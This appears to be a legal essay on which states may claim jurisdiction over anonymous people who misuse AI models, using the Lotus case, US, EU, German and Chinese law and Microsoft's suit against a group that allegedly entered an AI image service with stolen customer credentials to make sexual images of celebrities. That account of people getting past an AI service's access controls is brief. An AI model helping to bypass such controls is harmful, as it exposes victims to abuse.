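# Conduct, effects and nationality as grounds of jurisdiction over anonymous AI misuse

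## The problem: a known harm, an unknown person and an unknown place

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. States divide it mostly by territory. When a thief robs a shop in Lyon, French law applies, French police look for the thief and a French court tries him. France's jurisdiction is clear because the thief, the shop and the shopkeeper are all in France. Deciding which states have jurisdiction is harder when the parts of a wrong take place in different countries, and much harder when nobody knows which countries those are.

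In online misuse of artificial intelligence, someone (the "operator") often directs an AI model to produce a threat, a fraud or a fake picture and sends it from false accounts. The victim soon learns what happened, but not who did it or where that person was. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia under the placeholder name "John Doe". According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group had used customers' exposed login credentials to break into AI services, including Microsoft's, and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft did not know the defendants' names or where they lived when it first filed the suit. By February 2025 the company had named four people, who apparently lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

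Which states could apply their law to those ten people in December, and what could any state have done about it? Lawyers give three main answers to the first question: the state where the operator acted, the state where the victim felt the harm, and the state whose national acted or was harmed. All three depend on an older distinction between kinds of state power.

### The three powers

*The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the definitions in the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply that law to someone, chiefly through its courts. American lawyers call a court's power over a particular defendant personal jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to enforce is the state's authority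 to compel obedience through arrests, searches, seizures or the collection of money. The drafters separate the three because different rules govern each.

Some lawyers recognise only two kinds of jurisdiction, making law and enforcing it. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by European and Chinese experts, treats the work of courts as partly one and partly the other. Treating the courts' power to hear cases as a third kind is more useful for anonymous operators, because a court may have to decide whether it can hear a case against an unnamed person long after parliament has made the act a crime and long before the police can arrest anyone.

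A state can have the power to prescribe law without the power to enforce it. The penal code that Turkey adopted in March 1926 made foreigners liable to punishment for serious offences committed abroad against Turkish subjects. Suppose a Frenchman robbed a Turkish merchant in Marseille and stayed there. Turkish law covered the robbery, but Turkish police could not go to Marseille to arrest him. The legislators included this limit in the article, which applied "provided that he is arrested in Turkey".

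### The *Lotus* case

Five months later the article was at the centre of a diplomatic dispute. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier broke in two and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine, and gave the Turkish captain a slightly heavier sentence. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

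France argued that Turkey needed to point to a rule of international law entitling it to prosecute. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges split evenly, and in September 1927 the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

The majority of the Permanent Court of International Justice reasoned that international law comes from the consent of independent states, so restrictions on their independence cannot be presumed. It did recognise one firm restriction, that a state may not use its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Within its own territory, a state had "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and its courts to things that had happened abroad. Turkey could therefore try Demons once he was on Turkish territory. The Court added that Turkey would have broken international law if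 a Turkish warship at the scene had put an officer aboard the *Lotus* to take evidence, since only France had authority over a French ship on the high seas.

The judgment also had a narrower ground. The victims died aboard a Turkish ship, which the Court treated for this purpose like Turkish territory, so part of the offence had happened where Turkish law plainly applied. France and Turkey could both prosecute. The Court declined to decide whether the victims' nationality would have been enough by itself.

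Hardly anyone disputes the ban on using power in another state's territory, but the wide freedom to legislate about acts abroad is contested. Judge Loder, dissenting in 1927, thought that a state's criminal law could not extend to what a foreigner did in foreign territory without infringing the other state's sovereignty. At the International Court of Justice in 2002, the *Joint separate opinion of Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal* called the 1927 majority's statement of that freedom the "high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations", though the judges still saw some use for it against international crimes. Van Benthem and colleagues hold that a state now needs a permissive basis, meaning some recognised link between itself and the conduct. Their evidence is that governments cite a legal basis when they legislate for people abroad and object when others overreach.

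Serdy (2026) defends the judgment, while conceding that it meets "near-universal disapproval" and that three treaties, from 1952 onwards, reversed its result for collisions at sea. Serdy argues that one can drop the broad principle and keep the narrower ground. An arbitral tribunal did something close to that in 2020, when it found that India and Italy both had jurisdiction over the killing of two Indian fishermen by Italian marines firing from an Italian merchant ship.

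The dispute matters less for anonymous misuse of AI than its fame suggests. A state whose resident has been harmed has a link under any view. The disagreement matters in marginal cases, where a state's only connection is that people there can open the website. Customary international law recognises five kinds of link: territory, the nationality of the offender, the nationality of the victim, a threat to the state's vital interests, and, for crimes such as genocide, the shared interest of all states. The last two will seldom fit a fake picture of a private person, so jurisdiction will usually have to rest on territory or nationality.

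### Places that can connect the act to a state

A single act of AI misuse can have territorial links to several states, because the operator may be in one, the model may run in another, and the model's provider, the published output and the victim may be in others. The conduct test depends mainly on where the operator is, and the effects doctrine on where the harm occurs. Jurisdiction based on nationality does not depend on where the person is.

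Some of these places are less definite than they sound. A cloud company may spread one job over servers in several countries. For one kind of European deployment, Microsoft tells customers that it stores data in the region they chose but may process their prompts in any member state of the European Union. A provider can also have bases in more than one country. OpenAI, for example, has separate American and Irish companies that receive police requests (OpenAI, 2025). The place of publication is even less definite, because a website has a hosting company, a registry that administers its address, and readers anywhere with an internet connection. Van Benthem and colleagues mention a website's accessibility as one of the results that can count as happening on a state's territory. They doubt, however, that the country where a server happens to be located has much interest in what passes through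 it.

Plaintiffs can still rely heavily on such connections. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), no named defendant appears to live in the United States, yet the company pleads several ties to Virginia. The defendants used one web address ending in .org and another ending in .net, and both registries are in Reston, Virginia. Their software copied the generated images to an Amazon computer in the same state. Microsoft argues that people this skilled "necessarily understood" that they were relying on machines in Reston. That probably overstates what people think about when choosing a web address, and these are a plaintiff's allegations, but they show how many connections a case can have to a place its defendants may never have visited.

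### What a hosted model records and a local one does not

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and the operator reaches it over the internet, which leaves records. OpenAI collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, along with the prompts and files the user submits. For developers who connect their own software to its models, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. The provider can also see the network address a request came from, because its server needs an address to send the answer to.

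Governments have begun to ask for this material. American investigators of child sex crimes asked OpenAI to identify an unknown user, which Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* described as possibly the first such case. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 government requests for account details and similar data and disclosed data in response to 146. It also received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that in the first half of 2026, requests for account details rose to 620 and requests for content rose to 146. American police need at least a subpoena or its equivalent to get account details and a warrant to get prompts.

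None of this guarantees that the user can be identified. Someone using stolen credentials appears in the records under the name and payment card of the customer they were stolen from. The network address may belong to a relay, as it did in the Microsoft case, where one end of the tunnel into the image service was the Amazon computer in Virginia. The records gave Microsoft a starting point and a reason to go to court, and Microsoft says the lawsuit itself brought in more information. After the court let it seize a website the group depended on, members speculated about one another's identities in channels the company was watching and wrote to its lawyers to blame each other.

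A locally run model offers no such starting point. The operator downloads the model's files once and runs them on their own machine, so no company opens an account, charges a card or logs a request. The site that supplied the files may have a record of the download, but for a popular model that would be one entry among a great many, with nothing to tie it to a particular picture. The developer who released the model is still based in some country, but Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that it is legally unsettled whether such a developer is responsible for what strangers abroad do with its files.

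### Cases A and B

Two invented cases will serve from here on.

In Case A, an anonymous person uses stolen credentials to access an image model that an American company hosts on servers in Virginia. The person makes sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of a woman in Sydney and posts them on a website. The customer whose credentials the person stole has noticed the strange activity, and the company has matched the pictures to its logs.

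In Case B everything is the same, except that the person makes the pictures with a downloaded model on their own computer.

On the first day, this is what the woman, the police and the company can know between them:

| Connecting place | Case A: hosted model | Case B: downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the operator sits | Unknown | Unknown |
| Where the model ran | Virginia | Unknown: on the operator's own computer |
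| Where the provider is based | United States | No provider |
| Where the pictures appeared | The website, and usually its hosting company | The website, and usually its hosting company |
| Where the victim is | Sydney | Sydney |

Nationality divides in the same way in both cases: the woman can prove hers, and nobody knows the operator's.

In Case A, part of the wrongdoing, the generation of the pictures, thus happened in a known place. In Case B, the operator and the model are together in one unknown place, and only the harm and the publication are visible. This comparison assumes that the company has already matched the pictures. Without that match, the woman in Sydney has only the pictures, and the two cases look alike to her. If she guesses at a provider and asks for records, she may get nothing. OpenAI, for example, expects civil requests to contain enough to identify the account, such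 as an email address, and may be unable to find one from a name or network address alone. If a provider finds no records, she still could not conclude that she is in Case B, since the person might have used another company's model.

In Case A, a company that keeps its logs for only a month may have deleted the useful ones before a foreign request arrives, because mutual legal assistance, the formal route by which one state asks another for evidence, is slow. In Case B, the best evidence may sit on a single hard drive for years, but to read it the police must first find the machine or break into it remotely without knowing whose territory they are entering.

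## The case for jurisdiction where the operator acted

Under the conduct test, a state's law applies to a wrong if the wrongdoer committed it on that state's territory. Lawyers also call this subjective territoriality, because it depends on where the subject, the person who acts, was at the time. Suppose the person in Case B made the fake pictures in a flat in Manila. Philippine law could cover the act, Philippine police could search the flat and a Philippine court could try the suspect, all without another government's consent.

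Nobody seriously disputes that the Philippines would have jurisdiction in that case. People disagree about whether Australia, where the woman in the pictures lives, should then leave the case to the Philippines. Those who favor this argue first that it is fairer to the accused, because people can find out the law of the country they are in but cannot check the law of every country where someone might open a website. It is also more practical, because the computer, the phone and usually the suspect are in one place, within reach of one police force, and other governments know whom to ask. Applying a single law also avoids contradictions. A satirical deepfake of a foreign minister might be lawful in the country where someone makes it and criminal in the minister's own. If both laws apply, the stricter one in effect governs people in both countries.

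### Why some lawyers want fewer prosecutions from abroad

Arnell and Faturoti (2022) argue in *The prosecution of cybercrime* that the state where the offender acted should normally deal with online crime. They use the term transnational jurisdiction for a state prosecuting someone for things done while in another country. They accept that international law often allows this, but object that some governments, above all the American one, now do it routinely.

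Arnell and Faturoti argue partly from sovereignty. They read the *Lotus* judgment as treating it as exceptional for a state to prosecute someone who acted elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the wide discretion the majority gave states in 1927. Their argument is stronger without *Lotus*, because an online act can do scattered harm in countries the offender never thought about, and no treaty ranks the competing states' claims. Ideally, they would have judges identify a "proper law of the crime" by weighing where the accused acted, where the harm fell and how great it was, what the accused intended, and the person's nationality and home. They do not expect governments to agree on that soon, so in the meantime they want other states to defer to the state where the person acted.

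Supporters of conduct-based jurisdiction also worry about how extradition affects the accused. Gary McKinnon, a British man with Asperger syndrome, hacked into American computer systems from the United Kingdom. The British courts rejected his human rights arguments against extradition, but Theresa May, then Home Secretary, blocked it. In 2013 the United Kingdom introduced a "forum bar", which lets a judge refuse extradition in the interests of justice when the person did a substantial part of the alleged acts in the United Kingdom. Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking, was the first to use it successfully, in 2018. The High Court thought a British trial was realistic and told the Crown Prosecution Service to pursue one.

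Few governments can afford to pursue suspects around the world. The United States Secret Service, one of five American agencies that investigate cybercrime, had a budget of about $2.1 billion in 2019, though only part of it went to such investigations. Arnell and Faturoti add that when rich countries take over the difficult cases, the police and prosecutors of other countries never learn to handle them. Their example is Croatia, which extradited a Russian and a Macedonian to the United States, where a court in Nevada sentenced them in 2021 for their part in a fraud marketplace. The example is imperfect because they do not show that the two committed their crimes in Croatia. A conduct test gives priority only to the country where a suspect acted, which may not be the country that caught the suspect.

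Their point about deterrence is better. Criminals respond to the speed and certainty of being caught as well as the severity of punishment, and a distant state can usually offer only severity. Local police who took these crimes seriously could make offenders more likely to be caught. Arnell and Faturoti concede that retribution supports jurisdiction where the harm occurred, since the society that suffered it has the stronger claim to punish.

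They make six proposals:

- More states should join the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, which had 66 parties in March 2022.
- Richer states should help poorer ones to investigate.
- Prosecutors should take on cases even when all the victims are abroad.
- The parties should tighten the treaty's rule on extraditing or prosecuting suspects.
- Companies should do more to supply evidence.
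- States should strengthen sanctions against countries that shelter cybercriminals.

The proposal on extradition addresses a gap in the Budapest Convention. Under that convention, a state that refuses to extradite someone must consider prosecuting only if it refused because of the person's nationality or because it claims jurisdiction itself, and only if the other state asks. The Convention against Torture has no such conditions. It requires a state to either extradite a suspect or put the case to its prosecutors, though even this stronger duty applies only once someone has found the suspect on its territory.

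### The American version

American courts decide how far a statute reaches by interpreting it. Congress may regulate conduct abroad, but judges assume that it has not done so unless it makes this clear. This presumption against extraterritoriality helps avoid disputes with other countries and reflects Congress's usual focus on domestic problems.

Justice Alito's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH et al. v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023) described how courts decide whether a statutory provision applies to a claim involving foreign conduct. A court first asks whether Congress unmistakably instructed that the provision covers foreign conduct. If so, the claim can proceed within any limits Congress set. If not, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the people and interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct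 relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If it did, the claim can proceed even if other conduct occurred abroad. If it took place abroad, the claim fails, regardless of what else happened in the United States.

Although this sounds like a conduct test, the Court has not always looked for where the wrongdoer was. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares outside the United States complained of a deception that they traced to Florida. The Court decided that the securities law focused on purchases and sales of securities, not on the deception. The claim failed because the purchases had happened abroad, regardless of where the alleged deceivers had worked.

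In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court found that RICO, the American anti-racketeering statute, could apply abroad in some circumstances because it incorporates other offences that plainly cover foreign conduct, including at least one that can only happen outside the United States. The Court treated private suits for damages separately, requiring the plaintiff to prove an injury in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* notes that Justice Alito, who also wrote the trademark opinion, did not mention in *RJR* any need for the relevant conduct to occur in the United States.

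In *Abitron*, Hetronic, an American company that makes radio remote controls for construction equipment, sued six foreign parties, collectively called Abitron. They had once distributed its products under licence and later sold their own under its brand, mostly in Europe. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for sales worldwide. All nine justices agreed that the award could not stand and that Congress had not extended the trademark provisions to foreign conduct, but they split five to four on how to tell a domestic case from a foreign one.

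The majority reasoned that Congress had forbidden a particular act, the use of a trademark "in commerce" in a way likely to confuse people, so the use had to take place in the United States. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kagan and Barrett, thought the law was meant to protect consumers, so it covered a foreign seller's use that was likely to confuse consumers in the United States. She accused the majority of turning the Court's method into a "myopic conduct-only test" and relied on *RJR Nabisco*, where a domestic injury had been enough.

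Justice Alito answered that her approach would let lawyers repackage almost any foreign act as domestic by pointing to its effects. A trademark used in one country affects people in many others, and he predicted that the trademark system would collapse if enough countries reasoned as she did. The European Commission had told the Court that it would be "unseemly" for American law to police infringement in Germany. This is the same argument about clashing laws, and it is unusually strong for trademarks because countries have agreed by treaty that each will grant and protect its own, whereas no comparable treaty divides responsibility for deepfakes.

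The fifth vote for the majority came from Justice Jackson, whose separate opinion treats the place of conduct rather loosely. She imagined a German company that sells handbags marked "Coache" to American students on holiday. If the students carry the bags at home, the company has done nothing in the United States. If they resell them there, the company is using its mark in American commerce, although it never sold anything in the country. She added that on the internet a mark might be used in American commerce without any goods crossing the border. On this view an act can continue in places the actor has never been, which puts Justice Jackson quite close to the four justices who disagreed with the majority.

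Much therefore depends on the verb in the statute. If a law forbids making a sexual deepfake, a court following *Abitron* would look for the place where someone made it. If the law forbids publishing one, a judge who reasons like Justice Jackson could find that publication happens wherever people see it. The presumption is also only a guide to what Congress meant, and Congress sometimes overrides it. Arnell and Faturoti note, for example, that the federal computer fraud statute extends to certain computers outside the United States.

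### Where does someone using a hosted model act?

When a person in Vienna sends a request to a model in Virginia, either the typing in Austria or the process it sets off in the United States could be the act. Microsoft gave its view in paragraphs 23 to 28 of its amended complaint (2025) against the group accused of misusing the Azure OpenAI image service. Those paragraphs concern the Virginia court's power over the defendants, which is adjudicative jurisdiction, not the reach of American law. Much the same facts, all alleged by Microsoft, matter for both.

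Under paragraph 23, the case belongs in federal court because Microsoft is suing under four federal statutes, on computer fraud, copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering, with some Virginia claims attached. Under paragraph 24, the connections to Virginia itself are the .org and .net registries in Reston and the Amazon computer. A registry keeps the directory that points a visitor's browser to the right machine, so Microsoft argues that every visit to the group's sites depended on the registries in Reston.

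The argument from the registries would make jurisdiction too broad. If using a .org address counts as acting in Virginia, then a village choir in Wales with a .org website acts there every time someone looks up its concert dates. The Amazon computer is a better connection, because the copying of images that Microsoft complains about happened on it. It would still help to know whether the defendants chose a machine in Virginia or were simply assigned one.

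In paragraph 25 Microsoft turns from the defendants' acts to the consequences, alleging that the defendants knew they would do harm through computers in Virginia. In paragraphs 26 and 27 it asks the court, if the links to Virginia are too weak, to count links to the whole country, as federal Rule 4(k)(2) allows for some foreign defendants. These links include American machines and services supplied by Microsoft, Amazon, the internet company Cloudflare and the two registries, the harm to those companies and to OpenAI, and the spread of harmful material in the United States. In paragraph 28 Microsoft says that this federal district should hear the case because a substantial part of the events and equipment was here.

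Microsoft lists its Azure servers only among the links to the United States as a whole, and it does not allege that the machines running the image model were in Virginia. It therefore locates the generation of the images, the act most central to its complaint, less precisely than their later copying.

Investigation and discovery, the court-supervised gathering of evidence, located many of the defendants. Besides the four people it named, Microsoft placed others in Illinois, Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, while keeping the right to bring them again, to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed. Elsewhere Microsoft mentions one more person, in Florida. It placed nobody in Virginia. If people act only where they are physically located, at least nine countries could have claimed jurisdiction over part of the case.

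The complaint gives no home for four of the defendants, who are known only by online names. Microsoft accuses these four of using the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Most of the people it had located had allegedly supplied the tools and access, and the three users it located did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. A chart published with Microsoft's announcement puts national flags, including those of Russia, India and the Netherlands, beside the group's users to show where the company believed they were. Microsoft therefore had some idea of where the users lived, but its complaint did not state where the four alleged image-makers had acted.

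The lawsuit seems to have stopped short of a final ruling. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its operations up to June 2026, records that a court order let Microsoft seize the group's domains. The list mentions no judgment, although it gives later results for some other operations. An earlier case may indicate how such lawsuits tend to end. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two defendants who were still unnamed. Such orders are weak evidence that a court would accept the registry theory in a contested case, because when no defendant appears, nobody argues against jurisdiction.

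### The Chinese rule on servers

Chinese courts have gone further than Microsoft needed the Virginia court to go. They may hear a case solely because the server or other equipment used for the alleged wrong is in their area (Huang, 2019, *Personal Jurisdiction Based on the Location of a Server*). The rule began with online copyright and similar disputes, and in 2015 the Supreme People's Court extended it to all civil wrongs committed over the internet. In one patent case, a company in Hebei province advertised the disputed products on a website whose server was in Beijing. The Beijing court held that it could hear the case because the offer to sell had taken place on the server.

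A court in Nanjing gave a fuller justification in a dispute involving the shopping site Taobao. It reasoned that the infringement occurs when an instruction sent from the wrongdoer's terminal reaches a server, and that the wrong happens at both machines because both are essential. The court also thought that judges near the server could more easily gather evidence and have the material deleted. This reasoning fits a hosted AI model better than it fits a website, because a prompt is an instruction and the server does most of the processing needed to carry it out.

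Most other courts that Huang surveys, including American, Australian and European ones, generally ask whether the defendant directed the activity at the place in question. In one European case, the German company Sportradar kept football data on servers in Germany and Austria and supplied it to customers including a British betting firm. Sportradar argued that it could be liable only where it sent the data from. The European Court of Justice held that the wrong also occurred where people received the data, if the company had meant to reach the public there.

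Huang thinks that a server's location should not count by itself, and contrasts defamation with pollution. A French mine that poisons the Rhine does damage in France before the water reaches the Netherlands. A libel about a Dutch celebrity on a French server harms nobody until someone reads it, and the readers are Dutch. This argument also applies to deepfakes if the law forbids only publishing them, but if it forbids making them, the forbidden act is complete on the server before anyone sees the picture.

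Huang allows an exception for cases in which the server is itself the victim. Verizon sued people in Michigan who had allegedly sent millions of junk emails through its servers, seven of them in Virginia, and in 2002 a federal court in Virginia held that it could hear the case. The emails had clogged the servers, so the wrong happened where the servers were. Microsoft's claims include trespass to its computer systems, which is the same kind of wrong. In Case A, then, the location of the provider's servers is a good guide to where the provider was wronged, but a much poorer guide to where the woman in Sydney was wronged. Her only connection with Virginia is that a picture of her was created there.

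### Accidental servers and reluctant states

A weakness of locating the act at the server is that the server may be where it is by chance. When the High Court of Australia refused to treat the location of the publisher's server as decisive in an online defamation case in 2002, it asked how a user was to know which of several servers had answered a request. Operators who misuse AI services may have even less say over the server's location. Cloud customers often choose the region where their service runs, so when an operator uses stolen credentials, the victim of the theft may have chosen the location.

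Operators who can choose where to act may choose a place that is bad for everyone else. Someone could rent a cloud machine in a country with weak laws and run a downloaded model on it, a situation between Case A and Case B. Huang warns that a company might put its server in the state with the friendliest law and then ask that state's courts to declare that it has done nothing wrong. Plaintiffs can exploit the rule too. The Danish company Rockwool sued a company from Dalian, in north-eastern China, over a trademark. It brought the case in Jiangmen, in the far south, where the Chinese company's website had its server, and won.

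For these reasons, the conduct test is sounder when it is based on where the operator sat. That place is harder to fake than a server's location, and it is where the police will find the evidence. The main difficulty is that the state where the operator sat may do nothing. Arnell and Faturoti acknowledge that some cybercriminals choose a haven to avoid punishment. Their example, which relies on a 2007 work, is the Philippines, where the imaginary flat stood. They single out Russia and China as states that ignore or even encourage attacks on foreigners, and they admit that sanctions had not stemmed such attacks.

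Countries that are not havens can also be reluctant to prosecute. English prosecutors must ask whether a trial would be in the public interest, including the harm to the victim and the effect on the community, and Arnell and Faturoti accept that prosecutors may reasonably decline when the harm is all abroad. Lauri Love's case is awkward for their argument. He was in the United Kingdom, the evidence was available, and the High Court had kept him there partly because a British trial was possible, but the Crown Prosecution Service did not prosecute. He was still untried when they wrote four years later.

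There are also encouraging cases. Microsoft lists among its operations the disruption, by an American court order in November 2024, of a service that sold kits for stealing passwords. In February 2026 a court in Egypt sentenced Abanoub Nady and other members of the group to between two and three years in prison, which is roughly the result Arnell and Faturoti hope for. Arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 followed a similar operation. In both cases the American action against the websites came before the local arrests or sentences, so prosecution at home may not be an alternative to action from abroad.

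### What the test offers the woman in Sydney

In Case A, the model ran in Virginia. If sending a prompt counts as acting where the model runs, American law can apply under the conduct test from the first day, before anyone knows who the operator is. American prosecutors would have good reason to care about the stolen credentials and the misuse of the company's service, but less reason to care about the pictures. If the operator acts only at the keyboard, nobody can yet say which state has jurisdiction, and the provider's logs matter only for finding out.

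Case B involves no such choice, because the operator, the computer and the model were in the same room when the pictures were made. But the country is unknown, so the conduct test has a correct answer that nobody can use. Arnell and Faturoti want the states where victims live to send evidence and expertise to the state where the offender acted. Australia cannot do this because it cannot identify that state, and no government is likely to identify itself as the place where the offender acted.

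Chinese procedural rules address this problem in online copyright cases. If the place of the infringement and the defendant's home are hard to identify, the court may treat the place where the plaintiff discovered the material as the place where the wrong occurred. The rule is still worded in terms of territory, but it is no longer a conduct test, and in practice it lets the plaintiff sue at home.

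Finding the operator may not restore all the advantages of the test either. Someone who made the pictures on a laptop in one country may be living in another by the time the police identify them, and may have sold or thrown away the laptop. The state where the operator acted would still have the best claim to apply its law, but it would have neither the suspect nor the evidence, and it would have to ask for extradition like any other state.

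## The case for jurisdiction where the harm is felt

In Case B nobody knows where the operator, the computer or the model was, but the woman in the pictures can prove she is in Sydney. Under the effects doctrine, a state's law applies to an act done abroad if the harmful result occurs on the state's territory, so her location may be enough to establish jurisdiction.

The effects doctrine is close to an older rule, objective territoriality, which covers a foreign act when part of the offence takes place in the state's own territory. That was the narrower ground of the *Lotus* judgment. The effects doctrine can also count consequences that are not part of the offence. The difference matters for a fake picture, which may have consequences in many places even though the law makes only one of them, or none, part of the crime.

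### From aluminium to computer chips

The American effects doctrine comes from *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), a Second Circuit case about a cartel. In 1931 aluminium producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada set up a Swiss company, the Alliance, to give each of them a production quota. From 1936 a member that exceeded its quota paid a royalty, and the members agreed that metal they shipped to the United States would count towards the quotas. Judge Learned Hand held that the agreement broke American antitrust law, although the members had made it abroad and the one major American producer, Alcoa, was not a party to it.

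Hand took it as settled, and the Canadian company agreed, that a state may impose liability for foreign conduct that has consequences at home. He did not think that Congress meant to punish "all whom its courts can catch" for conduct with no consequences in the United States. He applied two conditions, that the parties intended to affect American imports and that they did affect them. Without the intent condition, American law might cover almost any cut in production in Europe or South America, since trade could carry the effects to the United States. Hand did not decide whether intent without effect could be enough, and assumed for the sake of argument that it could not.

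The effect was hard to prove, because imports had more than doubled under the 1936 agreement but had fallen from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent of domestic production. Hand thought neither figure was conclusive. He held that once the government had proved the intention, the Canadian company had to prove that the agreement had not reduced imports, because it had better access to the facts. This was a civil case, and a criminal court could hardly ask a defendant to disprove part of the charge, though the reasoning is attractive against an anonymous operator, who has better access to the facts than anyone.

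Later American formulations were looser. The Restatement (Third) of 1987 accepted jurisdiction over foreign conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect, unless exercising it would be unreasonable. American courts have since become stricter, as *Abitron* shows.

German law reaches a similar result by defining where an offence is committed. The *Criminal Code* (1998) applies to offences committed on German territory, and section 9 treats an offence as committed wherever the offender acted and wherever the result occurred, "if it is an element of the offence". If someone in Belgium posts poisoned chocolates to Hamburg and the recipient dies there, the killing is a German offence, because a killing requires a death. If the parcel were lost on the way, the attempt would still count, because the sender meant the death to occur in Germany. When the result does occur in Germany,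 section 9 does not require that the offender had Germany in mind. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) has much the same rule.

The proviso about elements narrows the German rule. Fraud requires a loss of money, so a scammer who empties a bank account in Hamburg has committed fraud in Germany. But a law against making a sexual deepfake may specify no result beyond the picture itself. The code's treatment of propaganda also suggests that visibility in Germany does not always count as a result. Under section 5, someone who shows certain banned symbols to the German public from abroad commits a German offence only if that person is German or makes a living in Germany. That provision would be largely unnecessary if section 9 already covered everything people in Germany can see. Nobody can check whether an anonymous poster meets the condition in section 5.

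The European Union adopted its own version in competition law. The European Commission had fined Intel, the American chipmaker, €1.06 billion for rebates and payments meant to keep computer makers from using chips made by its rival AMD. Intel's 2006 and 2007 agreements with one of them, the Chinese company Lenovo, concerned chips for delivery in China, and Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over those agreements. In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union approved a "qualified effects" test, under which European competition law applies if it is foreseeable that conduct abroad will have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union.

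The Court of Justice read all three conditions generously:

- **Foreseeable:** probable effects are enough.
- **Immediate:** the Lenovo agreements could have an immediate effect in Europe because they belonged to a strategy of keeping every Lenovo laptop with an AMD chip off the market, there as elsewhere.
- **Substantial:** Intel called the effect of the Lenovo agreements negligible, but the judges looked at its conduct as a whole. Otherwise a company could split one scheme into pieces, each too small for European law to notice.

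Hand required an intention to affect American trade, but the European judges required only that the effect be foreseeable. That is an advantage when nobody can question the person responsible about their intentions. The requirement that the effect be substantial is less helpful, because the judges were measuring harm to a market. A sexual deepfake may seriously harm one woman without having any detectable economic effect.

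### A hacker in Russia and a company in Connecticut

American prosecutors applied the same reasoning to computer crime. In early 2000 the Online Information Bureau, a company in Vernon, Connecticut, that processed card payments for internet merchants, began receiving unsolicited emails from a man who had its most powerful passwords. He described how somebody might steal its money and erase its files, and asked for about $10,000 to make the system secure. The prosecutors identified him as Aleksey Ivanov. Both sides agreed that he had been in Russia or a neighbouring country throughout, and he asked the court to dismiss the charges for that reason.

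In *United States of America v. Aleksey Vladimirovich Ivanov* (2001), Judge Alvin Thompson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut refused to dismiss the charges, for two independent reasons. The first was that Ivanov had intended to cause harm in the United States and had caused it there. Thompson found that part of each offense had occurred in Connecticut. Ivanov gained access to computers located there, and he possessed the card numbers in Vernon before he copied anything to Russia, because he controlled the machines that held them. The company also received his threat in Vernon. The second reason was that Congress had meant these statutes to apply abroad. In 1996 it had extended the computer fraud law to machines used in "foreign" as well as interstate commerce, after senators heard about a British teenager who had broken into an American air force laboratory. Ivanov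 was sentenced to four years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Man Sentenced for Hacking into Computers in the United States* (2003).

The judge thought the effects would have been enough whatever Congress had intended. After *Abitron*, an American court would probably begin with the statute instead, so the second reason is now the stronger one. Congress had widened the statute again by the time of the ruling, though the judge did not rely on the change. Since 26 October 2001, according to the text published by govinfo, the American government's document service, the law has protected computers outside the United States if people use them in a way that affects American commerce or communication. According to *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual, the old wording did not clearly cover an American who attacked a foreign machine, or a foreigner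 who hacked from one foreign country into another through American networks.

American prosecutors can now act even when the hacker and the damaged computer are both outside the United States. If someone uses stolen credentials on an image model that an American company runs in Ireland, for example, the American hacking statute probably applies because the theft affects an American business.

The reasoning about threats helps the woman in Sydney more than the reasoning about computers. If a threat does its harm where the recipient reads it, an operator who sends her a deepfake with a demand for money has done part of the wrong in Australia. It does not matter where the machine that made the deepfake is, or whether anyone ever finds it.

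### What the police know on the first day

The best argument for the effects doctrine when the operator is hidden is that victims usually come forward. The woman can take the pictures and proof of her address to the police on the day she finds them. The police then know which country's law to consider before they know anything about the operator. They need this early because investigators generally have to name an offence under their own law before a court will give them a warrant or a foreign government will help.

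An operator cannot undo the link to the state where the harm is felt by renting a server somewhere else. When the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the qualified effects test, it was concerned that companies could escape the law by meeting elsewhere if the law depended on where they made their agreements. An operator could likewise escape a rule based on the place of conduct by choosing a country with weak laws or lax policing. Unlike such a haven, the victim's state also has voters who care what happened to her.

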